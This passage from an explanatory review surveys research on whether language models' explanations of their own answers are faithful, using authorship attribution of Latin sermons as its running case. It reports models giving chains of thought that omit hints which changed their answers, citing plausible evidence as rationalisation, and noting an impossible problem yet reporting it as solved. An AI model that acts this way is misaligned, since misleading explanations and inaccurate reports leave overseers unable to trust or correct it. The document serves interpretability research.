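Rewriting the questions has an effect of 0.05 on the prediction, and matching the subjects has an effect of 0.50. If the explanations nearly always cite the questions and hardly ever the subject, they are mostly rationalisations. If the two effects were swapped, the same explanations would be faithful, but the model would be relying heavily on a feature that is weak evidence.

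The bottom right cell is needed to detect cases where either difference alone is enough to produce the answer. Suppose the four figures were 90%, 88%, 88% and 30%. Each edit on its own barely changes the figure, so a researcher who changed one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

A feature can also have little effect except in combination with another. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that Google's Gemma 3 27B made about a short computer function. The function adds its second input to a random number based on its first, but the inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in one run. Replacing only "max" cut the error rate to about 17%, and replacing only "min" cut it to about 7%, so each name caused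 few errors on its own.

Experiments support the conclusion that the model gave a real feature too much weight in this case. The names suggest a range, and in most programs they would be a good guide, but the function's arithmetic contradicts them. Adding a comment that explained the inputs' real roles lowered the error rate only to 73%.

### What an edit changes besides the feature

An edit to style usually changes something else too. Turning a preacher's question into a statement makes the passage less insistent, but it may also settle a point the preacher left open. Deleting a quotation from Solomon removes both a stylistic habit and some of the subject matter. If the prediction then changes, the researcher can't tell which change caused it.

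Luo and colleagues warn that removing one part of a text can change what the rest means. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when features are correlated. They have a second model make the edits, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues screen out experiments that change several things together, though they rely on a model's judgment to spot them. *LIBERTy* (2026) instead specifies in advance how features depend on one another, so that changing one also changes whatever depends on it. It therefore measures the effect of the feature together with its consequences, which may not be what the researcher wants to know.

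*LIBERTy* also distinguishes a feature's effect on a single text from its average effect over many. If removing rhetorical questions shifts the prediction towards "same author" for some pairs and towards "different authors" for others, the average effect can be zero even though the feature affects the prediction for every pair.

A model's answers also vary from run to run. If a model has an 80% chance of answering "different authors" on both versions of a text, and a researcher runs each version 50 times, the two observed percentages will differ by about six points on average. A second run on the unedited text, like the one in Desai and colleagues' test of dates, shows how large a difference to expect by chance.

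### Comparing mentions with effects

A rationalisation can go wrong by citing features that had no effect or by omitting ones that did. Luo and colleagues call the first kind unsound and the second incomplete. Matton and colleagues check for both at once. For each feature of a question, they estimate the effect of changing it and the share of explanations that cite it as a reason, then calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the share rises exactly linearly with the effect, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

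The study tested three models on 30 questions designed to provoke social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of each question. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also the two best models on the Latin sermons. The table gives the average correlation, with the 90% credible interval in brackets.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
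| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, but the individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. The low-income man is asking for help with measurements, and the rich man is checking the oven. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, although changing that had an effect of only 0.03. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64, but the explanations never mentioned it.

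GPT-4o usually answered that nobody could tell, and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. The question was ambiguous, but it was no less ambiguous after Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, and GPT-4o then often picked the man who had asked for help. They suspect that safety training had taught GPT-4o to decline questions about social groups.

Across the social-bias questions, the two GPT models consistently cited people's behaviour, whether or not it affected the answer. This resembles the second account of the Leander case, in which a model habitually mentions respectable evidence. The medical questions produced a similar mismatch. In one case, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on the answer, and never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32.

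Newer models still have the problem. Luo and colleagues ran a version of the test on 100 social-bias questions with two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and Google's Gemma 4 12B, and found correlations between 0.62 and 0.78. They changed the formula and reworded the questions, so the figures aren't comparable with the older ones. The larger Qwen model's explanations cited 25 features far more than their effects warranted, and 12 far less.

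The correlation between how often a model cites each feature and how much that feature affects its predictions hides some failures. It ignores scale, so a model could score 1 by citing one feature in every run and another in half of them, even if their effects were only 0.02 and 0.01. With only two features, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless the features tie on either measure. The correlation also depends on the prompt, since including an expert's list of features, as in the Latin study, can make the model mention features more often.

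### Planting a hint

Researchers can add a feature themselves instead of guessing which ones matter. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who planted biasing cues in prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answer or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

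Turpin and colleagues also adapted the social-bias questions that Matton later used. They added weak evidence to each question, such as what the two people were doing or saying, to test whether models would use it to justify choices that came from stereotypes, and the models sometimes did. In authorship verification, models could similarly use rhetorical figures to justify decisions made for other reasons, since the figures are always available and always sound relevant.

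In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, used multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. They kept the cases in which adding a hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, and calculated:

acknowledgement rate = cases where the reasoning credits the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer

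After adjustment for answers that changed by chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of acknowledging the hint was 25% and DeepSeek-R1's was 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a thorough explanation may still be unfaithful.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. In a simple keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answers shown to the user, so the measured rate depends heavily on which text is treated as the explanation.

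The measured rate also depends on the scoring method. Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user favours an answer, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance.

Models that don't reason at length before answering seem to credit fewer of the hints that influence them. Luo and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B credited 22.5% of such hints and Gemma 4 12B credited 12%. When Karvonen and colleagues asked the much larger Qwen3.5-397B afterwards why it had given its answer, it credited 38% of the hints that had changed its answers to factual questions, but none of the users' opinions that had changed its moral judgments.

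Hint tests measure whether a model's explanation omits a hint that influenced its answer, such as a professor's preference for answer B. An explanation that omits the hint may still describe the model's other reasons accurately, and one that mentions it may invent the rest. A hint is also a single added sentence, whereas the subject of a sermon runs through the whole text. Hint tests may also yield fewer and fewer cases, since a model that ignores hints produces none to count. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for contradictions without adding hints. Karvonen and colleagues cite one of its examples, in which a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of the two explanations must then support a false conclusion.

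### Editing the reasoning itself

When the reasoning comes before the answer, researchers can also change the reasoning without changing the question. Young describes an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them. How much the answers changed varied greatly from task to task. If a serious mistake in the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the reasoning probably wasn't producing it. But a changed answer doesn't show that the original reasoning described the cause of the original answer, because a model may follow whatever text it has just been given.

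In another variant, the model proposes the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could rewrite an input to change their own prediction. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and most of the edits were small. A successful edit shows that the model can find something that affects its answer, but this may not be the feature it named in an earlier explanation.

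### The case that explanations are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that explanations can be useful even though they are imperfect. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that it helps someone predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

In their test, a model judges a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, acting as the reader, sees the case, the answer and a new case that differs in at most two details. It predicts how the first model will judge the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then judges the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

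gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the reader is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one third. A negative gain means the explanation misleads the reader.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped a reader predict its answers, with gains ranging from 11% to 36.5% across models. The gain was smaller for moral dilemmas (6%) than for diagnosing diabetes (42.8%). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question the same way. One Qwen model scored 35.6%, for example, but even a perfect reader could have reached only 77.8%.

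These results are hard to explain if models choose their stated reasons without regard to how they decide. But a reader could also benefit from an explanation by learning what usually matters in heart disease, or by being reminded to pay attention to age. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

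That advantage is consistent but small compared with the whole gain. The replacement explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations. Most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could have supplied without knowing how the first model had decided.

Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations also led all five reader models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Most such failures didn't involve sensitive characteristics, though. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if education or occupation changed than if race or sex did. Mayne and colleagues think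 models often have trouble describing how they use relevant information.

Other reader tests have had mixed results. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026), which used both people and models as readers, also had positive results. Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour in real conversations, such as Gemma's error about "max" and "min", and found that ordinary models' self-explanations gave no benefit. They tried five reader models, from a small Gemma to Claude Opus 4.8. They suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since Mayne's cases listed a few separate facts and required a two-way decision, while Karvonen's were long, open-ended prompts.

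Authorship verification has features of both. The answer is binary, but the evidence is spread through a passage of prose, and nobody has divided it into separate facts in advance. The test would also be of little use for a model that nearly always gives the same answer. A reader could predict most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts on the sermons by always guessing "different authors".

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that it is hard to make sure any reader uses the explanation instead of their own knowledge of the world. It also cites an earlier experiment in which how convincing people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it let them predict the model.

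### Does a stated rule give the same answers?

If a model can state its rule precisely enough, a computer can apply the rule to the same cases and count how often the results match:

agreement = cases where the rule gives the model's own prediction ÷ all cases

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, came close to testing this with Claude Opus 4.6. They made 20 puzzles from points on a plane, labelled according to a pattern such as a spiral, a checkerboard or a set of rings. Opus 4.6 saw 160 labelled points and had to label 40 more, explain its rule and write the rule as a formula. The researchers used the formula to draw the boundaries between the labels.

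In 6 of the 20 puzzles, the predictions and the rule both fitted the true pattern. In another 4, the predictions largely fitted but the rule implied a different boundary. In the other 10, neither fitted.

Garnelo and Czarnecki compared the rules and the predictions with the true pattern by eye, and didn't report how often the rules matched the predictions. Only in the group of four is it clear that the model's predictions didn't follow its stated rule. In the ten failures, the bad rule might have produced the bad predictions, which would make the explanation faithful. The study therefore gives no overall rate of unfaithful explanations, but it shows that accurate predictions can come with a stated rule that would not have produced them.

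Another of their experiments suggests that the predictions may instead have depended on distance from the labelled examples. They gave Opus 4.6 only 60 labelled points from each pattern and had it label a grid of 400. Its labels agreed 91% of the time with a method that copies the label of the nearest example, and slightly more often with a statistical method that also relies on distance. But two methods can agree this often without working the same way. Similarly, even if a stated rule matched every prediction, that would show only that the rule describes the predictions on the cases tested.

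Explanations of authorship are rarely precise enough for this test. For example, GPT-4o's remark that two sets of rhetorical strategies "differ significantly" doesn't specify how much they could differ and still come from one author.

### Do explanations cite words that predict the label?

In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 label more than 100,000 film reviews, news articles and encyclopaedia-style descriptions and explain each label. To measure the evidence in the text separately, Patil trained simple classifiers that give every word a positive or negative weight for each label in the same tasks. For each text, Patil found the five words that most supported the classifier's label and the five that most contradicted it, then counted how many of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

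The table gives the results for one type of classifier, logistic regression, as the average share of words that the explanations mentioned.

| Texts | Supporting words, right answers | Supporting words, wrong answers | Contradicting words, right answers | Contradicting words, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

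Patil concludes that the explanations track predictive evidence in the text and aren't just rationalisations composed afterwards. The pattern does show that the explanations weren't arbitrary, but rationalisations would produce it too. In the paper's detailed account of the method, "supporting" and "contradicting" refer to the label the classifier chose. If the classifier correctly filed an article under business and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly chose sport, the words that contradict "business" may well be the sporting ones. An explanation written to defend "sport" would naturally cite those words, whether or not they had caused the wrong answer.

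Patil also tested the effect of removing words from the news articles. Accuracy was 85.4% with random words removed, 84.8% with supporting words removed and 87.7% with contradicting words removed, so the contradicting words did pull some predictions the wrong way. But he chose the words by how much they mattered to the classifier, not by whether DeepSeek-R1's explanations had cited them. Patil notes that the study measures agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness to the model's own process.

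### How to test the sermon explanations

The correlation with meaning that Schmidt and colleagues found can't show which of the two explanations for a wrong answer is right, but an intervention could. No published study appears to have tried one on the sermons, so what follows is a proposal.

Researchers would start with pairs of texts by one preacher that a model usually attributes to two different preachers. They would run each pair through the model about 100 times and record which features the explanations cite. For Leander, those might again be the exclamations and the quotations from Solomon. The researchers would then prepare several edited versions, and a Latinist would check each one.

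The first edit would remove the exclamations but keep their content. "O infinita humilitatis documenta!" could become "Infinita sunt humilitatis documenta" ("The lessons in humility are boundless"), which uses nearly the same words. The second edit would give the two passages the same subject but keep their difference in style. So much of Augustine's text survives that researchers could look for a suitable passage instead of writing one. A third version would combine both edits.

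The quotations from Solomon should be handled separately because they reflect both the preacher's style and the subject. One version could keep the subject but put Solomon's point in the preacher's own words instead of quoting him. Another could keep the habit of quoting but draw on a different biblical book, which would change the subject.

Two controls are necessary. One is a rerun with no edits, to measure chance variation, and the other is an edit of similar length to something the explanations never cite, such as the choice of connecting words. The table shows how to read the results. A "fall" means that the share of "different authors" answers drops by much more than it does under the controls.

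| Exclamations removed | Subjects matched | Both edits | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | Little change | Large fall | The exclamations drove the answer. The explanation was faithful and the model weighed them badly. |
| Little change | Large fall | Large fall | Subject matter drove the answer, and the exclamations were a rationalisation. |
| Large fall | Large fall | Large fall | Both contributed. An explanation that cites only style is incomplete. |
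| Little change | Little change | Large fall | Either difference was enough to produce the answer. |
| Little change | Little change | Little change | Something else drove the answer, such as an unedited feature or a general tendency to answer "different authors". |

With 100 runs of each version, a fall from 90% to 80% would be only about twice the standard error, so a single pair could reveal only large effects. Researchers could detect smaller ones by testing many pairs, or by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. A probability would also show changes too small to reverse the verdict.

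The model's explanations for the edited versions would also be useful. If the model gives the same answer without the exclamations but now cites long sentences, it may be choosing reasons to fit its answer, or several features may each have been enough to produce that answer. Shortening the long sentences too would help distinguish these possibilities.

Researchers should also try the same edits on pairs that the model correctly attributes to different preachers. If it stops telling the preachers apart once both texts contain exclamations, it was relying on the exclamations even when it was right.

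A large effect would show that the model relied on the exclamations, but not that it relied on them too much. To test that, researchers would need the likelihood ratio for such a difference, which they could estimate from the archive. If the ratio were 0.8, as in the earlier invented example, removing the difference should raise a careful judge's probability of shared authorship from about 44% to slightly over 50%. If the model's probability instead jumped from 10% to 70%, the model would have overinterpreted the exclamations, even though its explanation citing them was faithful.

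Other tests could supplement the edits. A reader could try to predict the model's verdicts on the edited pairs, first without its explanation, then with it, then with another model's explanation of the same verdict. Researchers could also ask the model for an exact rule, such as how many more exclamations one passage must contain before the model answers "different authors", and apply that rule to all the pairs. Without running the model again, they could count how often the published explanations cited each feature.

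Memory could complicate the results, because an edit may change a model's answer by making a famous sermon from its training data harder to recognise. The control edit would partly reveal this, since it also disturbs the wording. An experiment on a current model would show how that model reaches its answers, but could only suggest why GPT-4o attributed Leander's passages to two authors.

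## Why can a model describe a feature correctly and still misuse it?

GPT-4o described the exclamations and quotations in Leander's sermons correctly, so it made its mistake after identifying them. Research on language models and on people suggests five possible causes, and several could operate at once. Most of this research was not about authorship, so it matters what each cause would predict about the sermons.

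### Defining a concept without being able to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model may be able to define a concept without being able to apply it, whereas teachers assume that a student who can define asyndeton can also recognise it. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if a person could answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. A model that passes the keystone but misapplies the concept has "potemkin understanding", named after the villages that were supposedly only façades. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It then recognised that the two words don't rhyme.

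The researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychology. The 12 literary concepts included asyndeton and hyperbaton, which models had also pointed out in the Latin sermons. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then set three kinds of task:

- **Classifying:** deciding whether an example really is a case of the concept
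- **Generating:** writing an example under constraints, such as a set theme and a word it must include
- **Editing:** changing or completing an example so that it does or doesn't qualify

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers. The averages for literary techniques are calculated from the paper's figures for each model.

| Task | All concepts, seven models | Literary techniques, seven models | Literary techniques, GPT-4o | Literary techniques, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
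|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 27 | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| Generating | 40 | 40 | 25 | 42 |
| Editing | 40 | 34 | 25 | 33 |

The paper itself reports 55% for classifying, because it doubles that error rate so that guessing would score 100%. The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues reports 44%, but the figures for individual models are the same in both versions and average 55%. The literary scores for generating and editing are rough, since each model produced at most 12 responses per task and the researchers graded the responses themselves.

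*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study didn't measure how often people make the same errors. Both objections are fair. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think people wouldn't make, but they didn't test people to find out. The post also criticises the doubling, but mistakenly halves the scores for generating and editing, which the researchers hadn't doubled. Even so, it accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

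A model might misapply a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, or because its answers contradict each other. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then judge them in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its original labels about 32% of the time. The rate was less than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, so such inconsistency may be less common in newer models.

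No one appears to have repeated the 32-concept test on newer models, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The paper also tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could use each rule in five other ways, such as writing it as a program and repairing pairs that broke it. The models produced the right grid on 63% to 89% of 400 public puzzles, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

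Part of the drop is inevitable, because a model that takes five tests has five chances to fail. Beger and colleagues checked this with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials that repeated one kind of test five times. Much of the apparent gap between stating a rule and using it may therefore be ordinary unreliability.

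In the study, when a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its wrong answers agreed with the program about 21% of the time on the public puzzles. Low agreement is largely expected, since a wrong answer nearly always has to contradict a correct rule.

Schmidt and colleagues found that models generally didn't mislabel rhetorical devices in the Latin, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation for GPT-4o's sermon errors. But GPT-4o could have the same gap with the concept of evidence. It may be able to explain that preachers adapt their style to the occasion, yet fail to apply this when two passages differ. Researchers could check by asking it about the principle in one conversation and about Leander's passages in another.

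### Answers about language and the probabilities behind them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers who can read these probabilities can tell which of two sentences the model is more likely to produce, without asking it anything. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares this direct measure with models' answers to questions about the same material. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

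Hu and Levy tested six models, all older than GPT-4, on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Probabilities read directly from the models were usually at least as accurate as the models' answers to questions, and the two agreed less as the questions moved further from simple word prediction. A model that answers a grammar question wrongly may therefore still have the relevant information in its probabilities.

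The next question is whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities in particular. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical detail and calculated two preferences for each pair:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

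prompted preference = log P(answer "1") − log P(answer "2")

When the prompt showed both sentences, they averaged the prompted preference over the two possible orders.

A correlation between a model's answers and its probabilities wouldn't prove introspection. Almost any model trained on English will prefer "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied", so one model's answers will partly match every other model's probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers with the probabilities of all 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. If a model has privileged access to its own state, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

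Asking a model whether sentences are grammatical and measuring the probabilities it assigns to them both gave accurate judgments, but the two methods agreed only weakly with each other (kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance). The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25, and wasn't significantly higher than the correlation with a nearly identical model's probabilities. It was slightly higher than the correlation with an unrelated model's, but this difference disappeared after accounting for how similar the models were.

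A second experiment tested next-word choice instead of grammar. Two of its four sets of 1,000 items consisted of nonsense sentences and random strings of words, so the models could not agree simply because they knew the right answer. Song and colleagues again found no sign that a model had special access to its own probabilities.

This experiment is careful, but it concerns grammar and word prediction, and the probability of a sentence doesn't determine a verdict about who wrote it. Song and colleagues could test only models whose probabilities they could read, so they acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

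Binder and colleagues found some introspection when they trained models to predict their own behaviour. The models did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues object that the study didn't control for how similar the models were.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly generated weights for their features, and found that it could then report those weights with some accuracy. Faithfully explaining a judgment about authorship would require a similar ability, although weights from recent, deliberate training may be easier to report than habits absorbed from billions of documents. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in Claude's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected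 them about 20% of the time.

If GPT-4o had no privileged access to how it weighed the sermons, its explanations would help a reader predict a similar model's verdicts about as well as GPT-4o's own. Mayne and colleagues found something close to this when they swapped explanations between models, though a model's own explanations were still slightly more useful. Such poor access would explain why a model's stated reasoning can be a rationalisation, but not why the model gives exclamations too much weight.

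### Reasoning correctly and then acting otherwise

A model may also work out the right answer and not use it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a gambling problem. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons that pay different average rewards. A good strategy, called UCB, scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed it. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

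The researchers had Google's Gemma 2 27B write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the best button in 87% of its calculations. But even after a correct calculation, it chose the best button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% in the paper's introduction), it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

Gemma's written reasoning did affect its play in other tests, though it didn't determine Gemma's choices. With ten buttons, the models tried only about a quarter of them when they answered without reasoning, but the two larger models tried 65% when they reasoned first.

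There are good reasons to doubt that this result applies to reading texts. Much of Gemma's failure came from not trying unfamiliar buttons. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button at the start, it played almost optimally. A single question about two sermons offers nothing to explore. The scores also have exact values, whereas GPT-4o had no formula for the right weight to give an exclamation. Finally, Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and although Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly, they call for tests of the best ones.

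Two studies from 2026 test tasks closer to reading. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would accept altered definitions of technical terms. One altered definition states that a standby element takes over when a failure occurs, but omits that the failure must be in the primary element. In some cases, a model noted a possible flaw in the definition while reasoning but accepted it anyway. Both reasoning models also accepted 78 false definitions that at least one non-reasoning model rejected.

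*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes a similar failure. In five of the eight replies where one model noted the problem, it still calculated results for a state that couldn't exist, such as a beam loaded past the point of collapse. But in 25 of the 43 cases where one of seven stronger models missed an impossible premise, the model hadn't examined it.

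In the sermon study, this cause would produce explanations that describe how much one preacher's style can vary but still end with the answer "different authors". Neither of the two published explanations fits this pattern. GPT-4o's explanation was that the differences pointed to two writers, and its answer followed from this. The same cause may account for some of the wrong verdicts in AI-text detection that came with accurate explanations. Researchers could look for other cases in the thousands of published responses to the sermons.

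### What the prompt invites

A prompt that lists rhetorical figures, tone and sentence structure implies that all of them matter. A model that follows instructions will tend to report something about each one, so it may give a weak or irrelevant contrast as a reason for its prediction.

Requiring a yes or no answer may cause a different problem. A careful judge who thinks the odds are nearly even still has to pick one answer and defend it. A model could likewise weigh the evidence well but write a justification that sounds certain, particularly when the prompt tells it to act as an experienced philologist.

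Several results described earlier suggest that prompts have such effects. Claude found fewer same-author sermons when it had the expert list, detectors of AI text did better when they could answer "undecided", and asking small models to reason step by step changed their verdicts on deception.

The format of a comparison may matter too. Hu and Levy found that models judged grammar more accurately when they saw two sentences together than when they judged each alone. Those sentences differed only in the feature being judged, whereas two sermon passages differ in many ways.

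But feature lists can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 had no list when it decided that two film reviews had different authors because the films differed. Asking for observations doesn't always do harm either, since GPT-6.1 Sol was better at judging the source of a text's ideas when it wrote down its evidence first. Sol's prompt named no features and didn't force a yes or no, so the result is compatible with lists and forced choices being the problem. But Sol is also a far stronger model than GPT-4o, which could explain the difference just as well.

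An experiment could separate the two effects by giving a model the same sermons with and without the list, and asking for a yes-or-no answer in some runs and a probability in others. If the list is responsible, removing it should improve the answers even when the model must answer yes or no. If the forced choice is responsible, a model that can give a probability should answer close to 50% for pairs like Leander's, whether or not it has the list. A probability near zero both with and without the list would mean that the model overweights the contrast.

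### Inherited beliefs about style

People also see real features and attach the wrong meaning to them. In *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations* (1967), the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied a test in which patients draw a person. Many clinicians believed that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes, although research had not supported this. The Chapmans showed students drawings paired with unrelated statements about the supposed artists' symptoms. The students still reported the same pattern as the clinicians. The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation, a link that people perceive but the data don't contain.

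The drawings did contain unusual eyes, just as Leander's sermon contained exclamations. The students linked those eyes to suspicion because of a common belief.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often explain their own choices in a similar way. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they said they chose based on quality, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson think people often give reasons that their culture considers plausible instead of observing what influenced them. They cite experiments in which outsiders who were only told about a situation gave much the same reasons as the participants. Song and colleagues use similar logic when they compare a model with its twin.

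Language models learn from human writing, which includes much commentary on style. Critics often say an author loves exclamations or writes long sentences, but they seldom say how often the author does the opposite. A model could therefore learn the names of features and what people think they reveal without learning likelihood ratios. This is an inference about the training data, but it would account for explanations that sound expert but misjudge the strength of the evidence.

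Two experiments described earlier nearly test this in models. GPT-6.1 Sol's idea of how GPT writes and GPT-5.3-Codex's idea of how Claude writes code both resembled stereotypes that didn't fit the texts. But neither used the Chapmans' method of removing any real relationship from the data, so the errors could have other causes, such as outdated information about how a particular model writes.

A direct test would give a model sermons labelled at random with the names of two invented preachers and ask which features distinguish the two. Researchers would repeat this with many random labellings, because some features will differ by chance in any one of them. They would also ask the model, without showing it any sermons, which features usually distinguish preachers. If the model kept naming the same features whatever the labels, it would be reporting a prior belief. If GPT-4o's reasons in the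 Leander case also came from prior belief, another model should be able to guess most of them knowing only that GPT-4o had compared two sermons and answered "different authors".

Some inherited beliefs about style are right, as the case of hedging in AI prose showed, but a belief can be right about the direction of an effect and still be much too strong.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

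The best-supported explanation is that a model's answers about language are separate from its underlying probabilities. Song and colleagues tested this on many models with close controls, and intervention tests on other tasks also show that models' explanations depart from what drives their answers. This separation explains why models rationalise, but not why they give a named feature too much weight.

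The prompt is the second possible explanation. When researchers changed prompts, models drew different conclusions from the same texts, including the sermons, but these experiments did not isolate the effect of the list or the forced choice.

The gap between defining and using a concept ranks third among these explanations. Models clearly make such errors, but without a human comparison it is hard to say how unusual the errors are. Many of them also involve recognising a device, which GPT-4o did well in the Latin.

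Inherited beliefs about style come fourth because the evidence for them in models is indirect. But they would explain the Leander answer better than the other causes, since GPT-4o named real features and was wrong only about how much those features reveal.

A gap between reasoning and action is the least supported explanation. The most detailed evidence for it comes from a gambling task, and in both published explanations of sermons, the reasoning was as mistaken as the answer.

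## How can features be given the right weight and explanations be made faithful?

A language model can find a feature and still misjudge how much it proves, so many remedies take part of the judgement away from the model. The mildest, such as allowing the answer "undecided" or asking for observations before the verdict, still let the model weigh the evidence. Others use something other than the model to find the features, weigh them, or both.

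| Approach | What finds the features | What weighs them |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements in the prompt | Mostly a counting program | The language model |
| Concept classifier | The language model | A simple trained classifier |
| Grammar-based likelihood ratio | A counting program | A formula |
| Residualized similarity | A counting program | A formula, corrected by a neural network |
| Word probabilities | Nothing names any features | The language model's probabilities |

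### Measuring the features first

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied how easily a model could unmask an anonymous journalist. In its method, SALA, a program measures features such as word length, sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once. GPT-4.1 rates how positive and how subjective each text is, and summarises its style. GPT-4.1 then receives all these results in a prompt and estimates how likely it is that one person wrote both texts.

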